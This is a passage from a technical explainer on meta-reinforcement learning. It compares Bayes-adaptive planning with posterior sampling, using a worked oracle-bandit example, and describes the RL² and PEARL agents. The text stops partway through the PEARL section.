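# Explicit task inference and black-box recurrent agents in meta-reinforcement learning

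## Background: beliefs about the task and two ways to act on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent practises on many related problems so that it can learn a new problem of the same family within a few attempts. Two of the main designs for such agents are explicit task-inference agents, which have a separate module that estimates which problem the agent currently faces, and black-box agents, whose memory and policy learn together from reward alone. A black-box agent stores whatever it has worked out about the current problem in its memory, without a label.

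Both kinds of agent must decide how much reward to give up now to learn something useful later. Bayesian decision theory gives an exact answer, but computing it is feasible only for small problems. A popular shortcut works well on many problems and badly on some.

### Tasks, and the learner inside the agent

The standard model of a single problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step the agent observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. A reward function $R$ and a transition function $T$ determine the reward and the next state, and both depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final step, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards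 count for less. An agent that knew $R$ and $T$ could in principle compute the best policy without acting, but in an unfamiliar environment it has to act to learn them.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot cook. Every home has a different kitchen, and learning each one from scratch would take too long and could be dangerous. So the robot first practises in many kitchens and learns how to learn a new one. Each kitchen is a task, meaning an MDP drawn from a training distribution. The tasks usually share states and actions but differ in rewards, transitions or both. The agent is not told which task it is in.

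Learning then happens at two speeds. During meta-training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on many tasks and slowly sets its weights, the numbers that determine what its neural network computes. The weights then stay fixed, but the agent still adapts to each new task. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) explain how in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. The network receives its last action and last reward as inputs, and its internal activations change with every input, so its behavior at any step can depend on everything that has happened since the task began. The activations return to their initial values when a new task starts. This adaptation in the activations is the inner learner, and it can behave quite differently from the algorithm that set the weights.

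A meta-episode is the agent's whole interaction with one task. It may span several ordinary episodes, with the agent returning to a starting state between them but keeping its memory. Some designers count only the return earned after a few practice episodes, which encourages risky experiments early on. Others count every reward from the first step, so any reward lost by experimenting lowers the total. The theory that follows uses the second objective.

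### What the agent can know: the belief

A small game illustrates the theory. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) call it the oracle bandit in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, and it goes back to an experiment by Wang and colleagues. A bandit is a task with no states to move between, only arms to pull, and this one has eleven arms. One of the first ten is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's index, so its reward is 0.3 if the target is arm 3. The target is chosen at random for each task and stays fixed within it, so there are ten possible tasks, all equally likely at the start.

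The agent's belief is the probability distribution over the possible tasks, given everything it has observed so far. (Statisticians call it the posterior, and the starting distribution the prior.) Bayes' rule says how the belief changes after each step. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, write it for a general MDP; for a finite set of tasks $M$ it reads

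$$b_{t+1}(M)=\frac{b_t(M)\;p(s_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,M)}{\sum_{M'} b_t(M')\;p(s_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,M')}.$$

The update multiplies the old probability of each task by the probability of the latest observation under that task, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the oracle bandit, the belief starts at one tenth for each of the ten tasks. If the agent pulls arm 4 and gets 1, arm 4 cannot be the target, so the probability of that task falls to zero and the other nine rise to one ninth each. If the agent instead pulls the oracle and gets 0.7, the target must be arm 7, so the probability of that task rises to one. With noisy rewards, the same rule shifts the probabilities gradually.

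The belief is useful because it can replace the history. If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, the same action is best after both. Beck and colleagues trace the two agent designs to this fact. A black-box agent learns a function of the whole history, while a task-inference agent models the belief directly, because in theory the state and the belief are enough to choose the best action.

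### Planning with the whole belief

A belief does not by itself say what to do, and two agents can hold the same one and act differently. The exact way to use it begins by treating the environment state and the belief as one larger state, the pair $(s,b)$. The rewards and transitions of this larger problem are averages over the tasks, each weighted by its current probability:

$$R^+(s,b,a)=\sum_M b(M)\,R_M(s,a),\qquad T^+(s'\mid s,b,a)=\sum_M b(M)\,T_M(s'\mid s,a).$$

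Once the agent has seen the new state and the reward, Bayes' rule fixes the new belief $b'$. The result is again an MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP or BAMDP, and the agent knows all its rules. Its doubt about the task has turned into ordinary chance about which reward and which state come next. An action that teaches the agent something moves it to a different belief, hence to a different state of the BAMDP, and some of those states are worth far more than others. With $n$ steps left, the value of a state is

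$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R^+(s,b,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(s',b')\big]\Big],\qquad V_0=0.$$

The first term is the expected reward of the next step. The second is the average value of the state and belief that the action leads to. The equation includes no separate bonus for information, which adds value only to the extent that it helps the agent get more reward later.

The Bayes-optimal policy always takes the maximising action. Averaged over the task distribution, its expected return over the meta-episode is at least as high as that of any other policy that starts with the same knowledge of the task. A policy that knew the task from the start could do better, so its return is an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal return.

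The value of exploring depends on how many steps the agent has left to use what it learns. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf et al., 2019) therefore distinguishes the horizon $H$ of one episode from the horizon $H^+$ of the BAMDP. If the agent should perform well over the first $N$ episodes together, then $H^+=N\times H$. An agent trained to maximize return within a single episode has no reason to give up reward for information that it could use only in the next one.

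Nobody can solve the BAMDP exactly for most interesting problems. Zintgraf and colleagues list three obstacles. Designers usually do not know the right parameters for describing the tasks, updating the belief often takes too much computation, and planning is intractable even with a perfect belief because the belief space is continuous and high-dimensional. Researchers can instead train an agent to approximate the solution. From here on, a Bayes-adaptive agent is one whose actions depend on the whole belief and whose training counts return over the whole meta-episode, so that an informative action can be worth taking even if it lowers immediate reward.

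### Acting on a sampled guess

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one task at random from its belief and follows the policy that would be best if that task were the true one. After a while it updates the belief with what it has seen and draws again, so it never plans over beliefs. The method is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed the idea in 1933 for allocating treatments in clinical trials.

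In a bandit, posterior sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that each return a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has pulled the first two arms a thousand times each and is nearly sure that their success probabilities are close to 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried the third only a few times, and expects about 0.4 with wide uncertainty. A greedy agent would pull the first arm forever. Posterior sampling pulls the first arm about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second practically never. This is sensible exploration, since the third arm has a fair chance of being the best and the second has almost none.

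How long the agent keeps to a guess matters a lot when actions have delayed effects. Russo and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the agent starts in the middle and a reward lies $N$ steps away, at the left or right end with equal probability. An agent that draws a guess at the start of each episode and keeps to it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is within a single episode. An agent that draws a new guess at every step keeps changing direction at random and needs $2^N$ episodes on average to reach its first reward, which is 1,024 episodes for $N=10$.

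The method is attractive because it needs relatively little computation. The agent only ever has to solve an ordinary MDP, the one it has drawn. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves bounds on the reward that this loses over time in many classes of bandit. It is less clear whether the method should count as an approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces it as a common approximation to the intractable Bayesian solution. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls it a heuristic and points out that the rule does not come from dynamic programming, the backward calculation in the equation for $V_n$. The second description seems safer, because the rule does not take the number of remaining steps into account.

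### The oracle bandit, pull by pull

With ten pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the oracle first. The oracle pays 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.55. That payout identifies the target, which the agent then pulls nine times, earning 45, so the expected total is 45.55.

The agent should pull the oracle first, even though an ordinary arm pays $(5+9\times 1)/10=1.4$ on average and the oracle pays only about 0.55. The equation for $V_n$ gives the expected total if the agent instead tries an ordinary arm first and plays perfectly from then on. With probability 0.1 it hits the target at once and collects 50 in all. With probability 0.9 it gets 1 and has nine pulls left, of which it should use the next on the oracle, for about 0.55, and the other eight on the target, for 40. The average is $0.1\times 50+0.9\times 41.55$, or about 42.4, which is about three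 points less than it gets by pulling the oracle first.

Posterior sampling does much worse because it never pulls the oracle. It samples a task, such as "arm 6 is the target", and pulls the best arm in that task, which in all ten tasks is an ordinary arm with a reward of 5. The agent therefore rules out ordinary arms one at a time until it finds the target. The number of misses is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, and each miss gives 4 less reward than the target would. The expected total reward is $50-4\times 4.5=32$.

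Other horizons follow from the same arithmetic.

| Pulls in the meta-episode | Oracle first, then the target | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.00 |
| 10 | 45.55 | 32.00 |

With one pull, the Bayes-optimal choice is an ordinary arm, because there is no later pull to use the oracle's information. With two pulls, it is already better to start with the oracle. Wang and colleagues gave their agents five pulls. Their recurrent network learned to pull the oracle first, while Thompson sampling with the correct prior searched the ordinary arms. Kuo and colleagues use six pulls and a discount factor of 0.95, which changes the totals but not the best policy.

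Both agents hold an exact belief throughout. They start with the same ten probabilities and update them by the same rule, and if somebody showed the sampling agent the oracle's payout, it would pull the target from then on, as the other agent does. The difference of 13.55 points comes entirely from how the agents turn the belief into an action, so an agent's accurate belief is weak evidence about how it explores.

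The gap also grows with the number of arms. With $K$ ordinary arms and an oracle whose reward is the target's index divided by $K$, posterior sampling loses $2(K-1)$ on average compared with an agent that knows the target from the start, or 18 for ten arms and 198 for a hundred. An agent that pulls the oracle first never loses more than 5. In an older version of the game, from *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, the loss of Thompson sampling also rises in proportion to the number of arms, while a rule that weighs expected loss against the information gained has a loss that does not depend on that number.

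The oracle bandit is an extreme case, designed to expose one weakness of posterior sampling. Russo and colleagues note that posterior sampling suits problems in which the best way to learn which action is optimal is to test the promising ones, and many practical bandits are of that sort. But the weakness also appears without an oracle. Zintgraf and colleagues compare hand-coded strategies in a small grid with a goal hidden in one of several cells. The Bayes-optimal strategy searches the candidate cells efficiently. Posterior sampling picks a cell, walks there by the shortest route, and then picks another, often revisiting cells on the way. The Bayes-optimal strategy performs as well as an agent that knows the goal by the second episode, while posterior sampling takes six episodes to reach that level.

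Posterior sampling can also explore too much. In the example with three arms, it still has an 18% chance of choosing the uncertain third arm on the last pull, when learning is no longer useful and the first arm's average reward is 0.2 higher. Russo and colleagues make the same point with a gambler who has time for fewer pulls than there are arms, and who does better to settle for the best of the first few arms than to keep looking.

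### Tools for building such agents

The trained agents in this literature replace the exact calculations with neural networks, and a handful of techniques recur in nearly all of them.

A recurrent network has a memory called the hidden state, which is a vector of numbers. At each step, the network combines its previous hidden state with the new observation, the last action and the last reward to produce the next hidden state, using the same weights each time. In meta-reinforcement learning, the hidden state carries over between episodes within a task and is reset when the task changes. It can therefore serve as a running summary of the meta-episode, but this summary is not guaranteed to be a belief about the task.

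On-policy methods update the policy only with experience that the current policy has just generated, and then discard that experience. Off-policy methods also learn from older experience, including experience from quite different policies, so they need fewer interactions with the environment. Beck and colleagues consider this the main advantage of off-policy methods.

Many off-policy methods learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that has learned the Q-values picks the action with the highest one. In a BAMDP the state includes the belief, so an action's Q-value already includes the value of the information the action reveals. In the oracle bandit, 45.55 and 42.4 are the Q-values of the two kinds of first pull.

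The last technique, approximate inference, allows beliefs over tasks that cannot be listed one by one. Instead of assigning a probability to each task, the agent represents the unknown task with a latent variable, a short vector usually written $z$ or $m$. An encoder network, often recurrent, reads the experience so far and outputs a distribution $q$ over this vector, typically a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each component. A decoder network predicts rewards and transitions from a value of the vector. If the predictions are good, the vector must contain what distinguishes one task from another. Designers who have a description of the true task during meta-training, called privileged information, can train the encoder to predict it directly.

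A penalty keeps the encoder honest about its uncertainty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

$$KL(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. In the oracle bandit, the divergence of the new belief from the old one measures how much the agent learned from a pull. With logarithms to base 2, a first pull of the oracle gives $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits, and a first miss on an ordinary arm gives $\log_2(10/9)$, about 0.15 bits.

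The encoder and decoder are trained to maximise the accuracy of the predictions minus the KL divergence between $q$ and a prior. The prior is either a fixed distribution or, in the agents of Zintgraf and colleagues and of Kuo and colleagues, the encoder's own output one step earlier. The KL term penalises moving the belief away from the prior, so training favours moving it only as far as the new evidence improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* why this counts as inference. For a fixed decoder, maximising the objective (the evidence lower bound, or ELBO) is the same as finding the distribution closest to the true posterior among those the encoder can express.

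How closely the encoder's output matches the true belief depends on design choices. A Gaussian cannot represent every belief, and practitioners often scale the penalty down. Kuo and colleagues multiply it by 0.01, and with such a weight the mathematical guarantee no longer holds exactly. Researchers therefore have to measure the match in tasks small enough that they can compute the true belief.

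## RL²: a recurrent network trained only on reward

One way to build a Bayes-adaptive agent is to leave out an explicit belief and rely on training to put something equivalent into the memory. Two groups published nearly the same agent of this kind in 2016. *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), gave the approach its usual name, which reflects that a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network that is itself a fast reinforcement learning algorithm. The other group was Wang and colleagues, whose agents played the oracle bandit.

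### The agent and its training loop

At every step the RL² network receives four inputs: the current state, the action it has just taken, the reward that followed, and a flag $d$ that equals 1 if an episode has just ended. The updated hidden state then determines the probability of each action:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_t,\,d_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

The network $f_\theta$ is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, with 256 units. The hidden state $h_t$ has to hold everything the agent learns about the task.

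When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their agent's inputs, it played bandits at chance level. The network also needs the last action as an input, because it outputs only probabilities, from which the agent's arm is sampled. The flag marks a jump back to the starting state as a reset, which the network might otherwise treat as part of the environment's dynamics. Wang and colleagues' agent has no such flag. In bandits it receives the current step number instead, which determines how many pulls remain, and a Bayes-optimal policy depends on that. Duan and colleagues' network must keep count by itself.

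Training repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a task from the training distribution and sets the hidden state to its initial value.
2. The agent plays $n$ episodes of that task, and the hidden state carries over from each to the next.
3. The trainer adds up the rewards of all $n$ episodes, usually with a discount for later ones.
4. After a large batch of such meta-episodes, an on-policy algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average total.

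Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimization for the last step, and Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic. Both are general-purpose algorithms with nothing specific to meta-learning. No part of the loop computes a belief about the task, and no term in the objective rewards a correct guess about it. Duan and colleagues call the meta-episode a "trial", and Wang and colleagues call it an "episode".

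### Why this objective is already the BAMDP objective

In each meta-episode, the RL² trainer samples one task and gives the agent that task's actual rewards. It never uses the averaged rewards $R^+$ and transitions $T^+$ of the BAMDP. Dorfman and colleagues prove that this still amounts to solving the BAMDP. Their proposition is close to an earlier argument by Ortega, Wang and colleagues in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019).

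Take any policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from the history alone, and let $h_t$ now stand for that history. Suppose that all tasks share the same distribution of starting states. Apart from a factor for the starting state, the probability that the trainer draws task $M$ and the agent then lives through $h_t$ is

$$P(M,h_t)=p(M)\prod_{k<t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\;p(s_{k+1},r_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,M).$$

To get the probability of $M$ given $h_t$, divide by the sum of this expression over all tasks. The factors $\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$ are the same for every task, because the policy does not know which task it is in, so they cancel. What is left is the prior times the probability of the observations, rescaled to sum to one, and that is the belief $b_t(M)$. The next observation therefore has the distribution

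$$P(s_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_M b_t(M)\;p(s_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,M).$$

From the agent's side, then, the next reward has the mean $R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)$ and the next state follows $T^+$. Adding up over the meta-episode gives

$$\sum_M p(M)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_{t+1}\,\Big|\,M,\pi\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The left side is the average return that the RL² trainer estimates by sampling, and the right side is the return of the same policy in the BAMDP. They are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

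For example, suppose the trainer runs the agent on a million oracle bandit tasks, and in many of them the agent pulls arm 4 and gets 1. If it pulls arm 6 next, arm 6 will give 5 in about one ninth of those cases, for an average reward of about 1.44. One ninth is exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives after a miss on arm 4, but the trainer never has to apply the rule. It only draws the target at random, and the tasks consistent with what has happened so far then have the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". The network learns to do this inference during meta-training, which takes a great many samples, and afterwards needs only one pass through $f_\theta$ per step.

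The cancellation fails if whoever picks the actions knows the task. An expert who knows that arm 7 is the target pulls arm 7, and that choice reveals the target. So the actions in the loop have to come from the agent's own policy or from another policy that sees only the history.

### The loss decides how the agent explores

A recurrent network that takes in the whole history does not have to become a Bayes-adaptive agent. Ortega and colleagues give a second recipe, which uses the same kind of network, the same random draw of tasks and the agent's own actions, but replaces reward with imitation. During training an expert policy $\pi^*_M$, the best one for the task at hand, shows what it would do at each step, and the loss is

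$$\ell_t=-\sum_a \pi^*_M(a\mid h_t)\,\log\pi(a\mid h_t).$$

The network does not see $M$, so the best it can do is to match the experts on average, with each expert weighted by the belief:

$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\sum_M b_t(M)\,\pi^*_M(a\mid h_t).$$

This is posterior sampling, so in the oracle bandit a network that imitates the experts perfectly will never pull the oracle. A network trained on reward takes the same inputs and could start with the same weights, but its optimal policy is to pull the oracle first. Whether a black-box agent learns to seek information thus depends on its training signal, not just its architecture.

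### What the theorem leaves open

The derivation proves that Bayes-optimal behaviour maximises RL²'s training objective, but not that the network can represent such behaviour or that training finds it. The behaviour is optimal only for the tasks, number of steps and discount factor that the designers chose. An agent trained on one distribution of tasks has the wrong prior for another.

The other two statements are empirical. Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss, which they call "a very strong assumption". The network's memory also has to be large enough to distinguish all histories that require different behaviour. In the worst case, when no two histories are interchangeable, the number of cases the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the meta-episode. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal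 agents*, tested the theory on prediction and bandit problems small enough to solve exactly, and found that trained agents closely resemble the Bayes-optimal ones. They also show that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-training, so training doesn't move an agent away from such a solution, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches one from random weights.

### What training found: bandits and random MDPs

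Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed algorithms for the same problems. In their bandits, each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise 0. The algorithms included posterior sampling with the correct prior, UCB1, which pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and the Gittins index. This index, which the researchers had to approximate, gives the Bayes-optimal choice for independent arms when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted.

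The second test used randomly generated MDPs with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. Here posterior sampling draws a new MDP from its posterior at the start of each episode. BEB adds a bonus for states and actions the agent has rarely tried, and OPSRL is an optimistic version of posterior sampling. The table gives the average total reward.

| Problem | Posterior sampling | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
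|---|---|---|---|
| 50 arms, 10 pulls | 5.2 | 6.6 (UCB1) | 6.8 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 64.5 | 85.2 (Gittins) | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 427.2 | 463.7 (Gittins) | 438.9 |
| Random MDP, 10 episodes | 138.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
| Random MDP, 50 episodes | 904.4 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| Random MDP, 100 episodes | 1939.5 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

RL² compares best with other methods when the meta-episode is short. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, posterior sampling spends many of its pulls on arms it won't have time to exploit, while the recurrent network has learned to settle on an arm early. Duan and colleagues explain the result for short MDPs similarly: ten episodes are too few to estimate the whole environment, and an agent optimised for exactly ten episodes exploits sooner. The advantage disappears as the meta-episode gets longer, and in the MDP experiments with the most episodes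 RL² falls behind even plain posterior sampling.

Duan and colleagues also trained the same network by supervised learning to copy the choices of the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, this network matched the Gittins index, while RL² had fallen about 25 points short. The 256 recurrent units could therefore represent a near-optimal strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to find. Duan and colleagues attribute the gap to the outer algorithm, but part of it may come from the objective. They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a reward 300 pulls away only about 5% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas the table adds up rewards without a discount.

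### Mazes, and an arm worth paying for

For a larger test, Duan and colleagues placed the agent in randomly generated mazes that it saw only as images from a first-person view. The maze and its target stayed fixed for two episodes, so a good agent would explore in the first and walk straight to the target in the second. On new mazes of 5 by 5 cells, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second run was no longer than the first. In mazes of 9 by 9 cells, larger than any in training, that share fell to 71.4%. When the agent continued for five episodes in the small mazes, its runs got no shorter after the second (43.9 steps in the fifth). Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with the random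 initial weights.

Wang and colleagues examined what kind of learner this training produces. On two independent arms with 100 pulls, their recurrent agent lost less reward than posterior sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. They then trained agents on pairs of arms whose success probabilities always sum to one, so that pulling either arm gives information about both. On such pairs, these agents did about as well as the Gittins index and clearly better than an agent trained on independent arms. But training on linked arms hurt performance on independent arms. The theory predicts both results for a learner that uses its training distribution as its prior, and such a prior can be wrong for the test tasks.

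In these bandits an agent can do well by always pulling the arm that looks best. That is not enough in the oracle bandit, where an agent trained only on reward learned to pull the oracle first, giving up immediate reward for information. The agent was an LSTM (another common recurrent network) with only 48 units.

The result is less automatic than the theorem may suggest, because pulling the oracle increases total reward only if the network already knows how to read the oracle's reward and pull the matching arm. Until the network learns this, the reward signal pushes it away from the oracle. Wang and colleagues fed in the last reward as a code with a separate input for each possible value. They also added a bonus for random behaviour that started high and fell to zero during training, which presumably kept enough oracle pulls in the data. Even with a discount factor of 0.8, pulling the oracle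 first is better. Over five pulls, it gives a discounted reward of about 12.4, compared with about 10.0 for pulling an ordinary arm first, even with perfect play afterwards.

Another task tests one-shot learning with images. In each meta-episode, the agent sees the same two unfamiliar pictures ten times, in varying positions, and one of them always carries the reward. From the second round on, a well-trained agent always chose the rewarded picture, including when the pictures had not appeared in training. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the maximum score with two stacked LSTMs, and 26% with a single LSTM. Since some runs found the solution, the network could evidently represent it, but most runs did not learn it.

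### From small recurrent networks to transformers and language models

Later researchers mostly kept the objective and changed the memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the development from RL², whose original form did poorly on harder robotics benchmarks, to agents with transformers. A recurrent network must compress past steps into one vector of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a window of them and uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the ones that matter now.

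DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team took the largest step in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, many of which have hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. The two-player version has 533 million parameters, 265 million of them in the transformer. During training, each task lasted between one and six episodes. Given more attempts, the single-player version raised its score on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as fast as human players. A plain GRU of the same total size failed to adapt in this world. Adding attention over stored activations recovered most of the transformer's performance. The comparison does not show whether the GRU was unable to represent the strategy or training could not find it. The Gittins experiment had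 separated these two explanations for bandits.

AdA also differs from RL² in ways that matter for the theory. An automatic curriculum picks tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, so the task distribution keeps shifting during training. If the equivalence applies, it applies to that shifting distribution, not the one the designers originally sampled from. The agent also learns to predict its own future rewards, so it is not trained on reward alone. AdA still belongs with RL², because its designers describe their setting as black-box meta-reinforcement learning and its architecture contains no module that estimates the task. Hoppmann and Scholz instead class it as a transformer version of VariBAD, an agent with an explicit task-inference module.

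Some large agents that adapt from their history have a different objective. LDM-v0, the model in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026), is a transformer for many reinforcement learning environments, trained by supervised learning on actions. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that how such a model explores depends on whose actions it learns to predict.

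The RL² objective has since been applied to language models, where the text of everything that has happened so far replaces the hidden state. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. After each failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection that it can read during the next one. The training return includes later attempts, each discounted by a factor of 0.6, so an early failure that makes a later success more likely can still earn credit. The control was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of attempts per update, but with independent attempts. Linked attempts gave a higher success rate than the control by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

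Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the skill carries over to other kinds of problem. They trained models on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and Blackjack, with three episodes per task and a reward equal to the number of episodes won. They then tested the models on two games outside the training set, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a far stronger general model. The BAMDP argument does not cover this success, because neither game has any weight in the prior that training supplied. The model presumably gets much of what it needs from its earlier training on text. Memory remains a limit here too, because the models can hold only 32,768 tokens of text. Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes so that the whole history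 would fit.

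## PEARL: a policy that acts on one sampled guess

The recurrent agents of 2016 discarded their experience after every update, so meta-training needed a very large number of interactions with the environment. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced PEARL ("probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL"), an agent that learns off-policy and can therefore reuse old data. PEARL has since become a standard baseline.

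PEARL has two parts. An encoder turns the agent's experience in the current task into a Gaussian belief over a latent task variable $z$. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ receives the state and one value of $z$, drawn at random from that belief. Since the policy has no memory of its own, whatever the agent has found out about the task reaches its actions only through this draw. On a new task, with all weights frozen, the agent proceeds as follows:

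1. It has no experience yet, so it draws $z$ from the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every component.
2. It plays a whole episode with this one value of $z$.
3. It adds the new transitions to its stored experience, which Rakelly and colleagues call the context, and the encoder computes a new belief from all of it.
4. It draws a new $z$ for the next episode and continues from step 2.

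### One Gaussian per transition

A transition is a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The encoder processes each transition separately and outputs a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ for every component of $z$. The belief is the product of these Gaussians, rescaled to sum to one, which is again a Gaussian:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_n\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_n\frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

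Suppose $z$ has one component, and two transitions give means of 1 and 2 with variances of 1 and 0.5. The inverse variances, 1 and 2, sum to 3, so the belief has a variance of $1/3$. Its mean is $(1\times 1+2\times 2)/3$, or about 1.67, which is closer to the second transition's mean because the encoder is more certain about that transition. In the next episode the agent acts on a draw from this Gaussian. The draw falls between 1.09 and 2.24 about two thirds of the time.

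The product doesn't depend on the order of the transitions. This suits an MDP, where the belief about the task doesn't depend on their order either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor per transition. Order can matter if the state leaves something out, such as whether the agent has pulled a lever that opens a door later. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov et al., 2019) points out that PEARL's memory does not extend easily to such partially observed tasks. Where this memory does apply, the encoder can process all transitions in parallel, and training doesn't have to send gradients back through hundreds of time steps.

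### Two batches of data

PEARL builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a general off-policy method with two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high Q-values while keeping some randomness. PEARL stores the experience from each training task in a buffer.

Every update uses two batches from the same task. The encoder turns the first, the context batch, into a belief, from which PEARL samples one $z$. The context batch contains only recent data, which the agent collects afresh every 1,000 optimisation steps. The second batch trains the actor and the critic, with $z$ attached to every state. It comes from the whole buffer, including data from much older versions of the policy, and this reuse is why PEARL needs so few new interactions.

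The separation matters because on a new task the encoder will receive data from the agent's current way of exploring. An exact belief would not depend on how the agent explores, because the probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel out, as they did for RL². But the encoder is a neural network, which is reliable only on inputs similar to those it was trained on. Rakelly and colleagues found that recent data was a workable compromise between freshly collected data, which requires more interaction with the environment, and old data, which differs too much from what the encoder will receive on a new task.

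### The encoder learns from the critic's error

PEARL has no decoder, and nothing in its training asks the encoder to predict rewards or transitions. The encoder learns from the critic's loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a,z)-(r+\gamma\,\bar V(s',\bar z))\big)^2\Big],\qquad z\sim q(z\mid c).$$

Here $c$ is the context and $\bar V$ is a slowly changing estimate of the value of the next state. The bar over the second $z$ means no gradient flows through it. Rakelly and colleagues leave the discount factor $\gamma$ implicit. The gradient flows from the critic's estimate through $z$ into the encoder, which learns to produce values of $z$ that help the critic predict future reward.

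The encoder's full loss adds the usual KL penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising the training tasks. It also keeps the first sample usable. That sample comes from the prior, and if the encoder placed every training task far from the prior, the policy would not have trained on the values it receives in the first episode.

Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder on the actor's return and on the reconstruction of states and rewards, but the critic's error worked best in their experiments. One plausible reason is that a critic needs only the differences between tasks that change the expected reward, so the encoder for a robot cook, for example, would not have to infer the colour of the walls.

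### Why a draw cannot replace the belief

PEARL explores by posterior sampling. It differs from a Bayes-adaptive agent in two design choices, and fixing the first would not remove the second.

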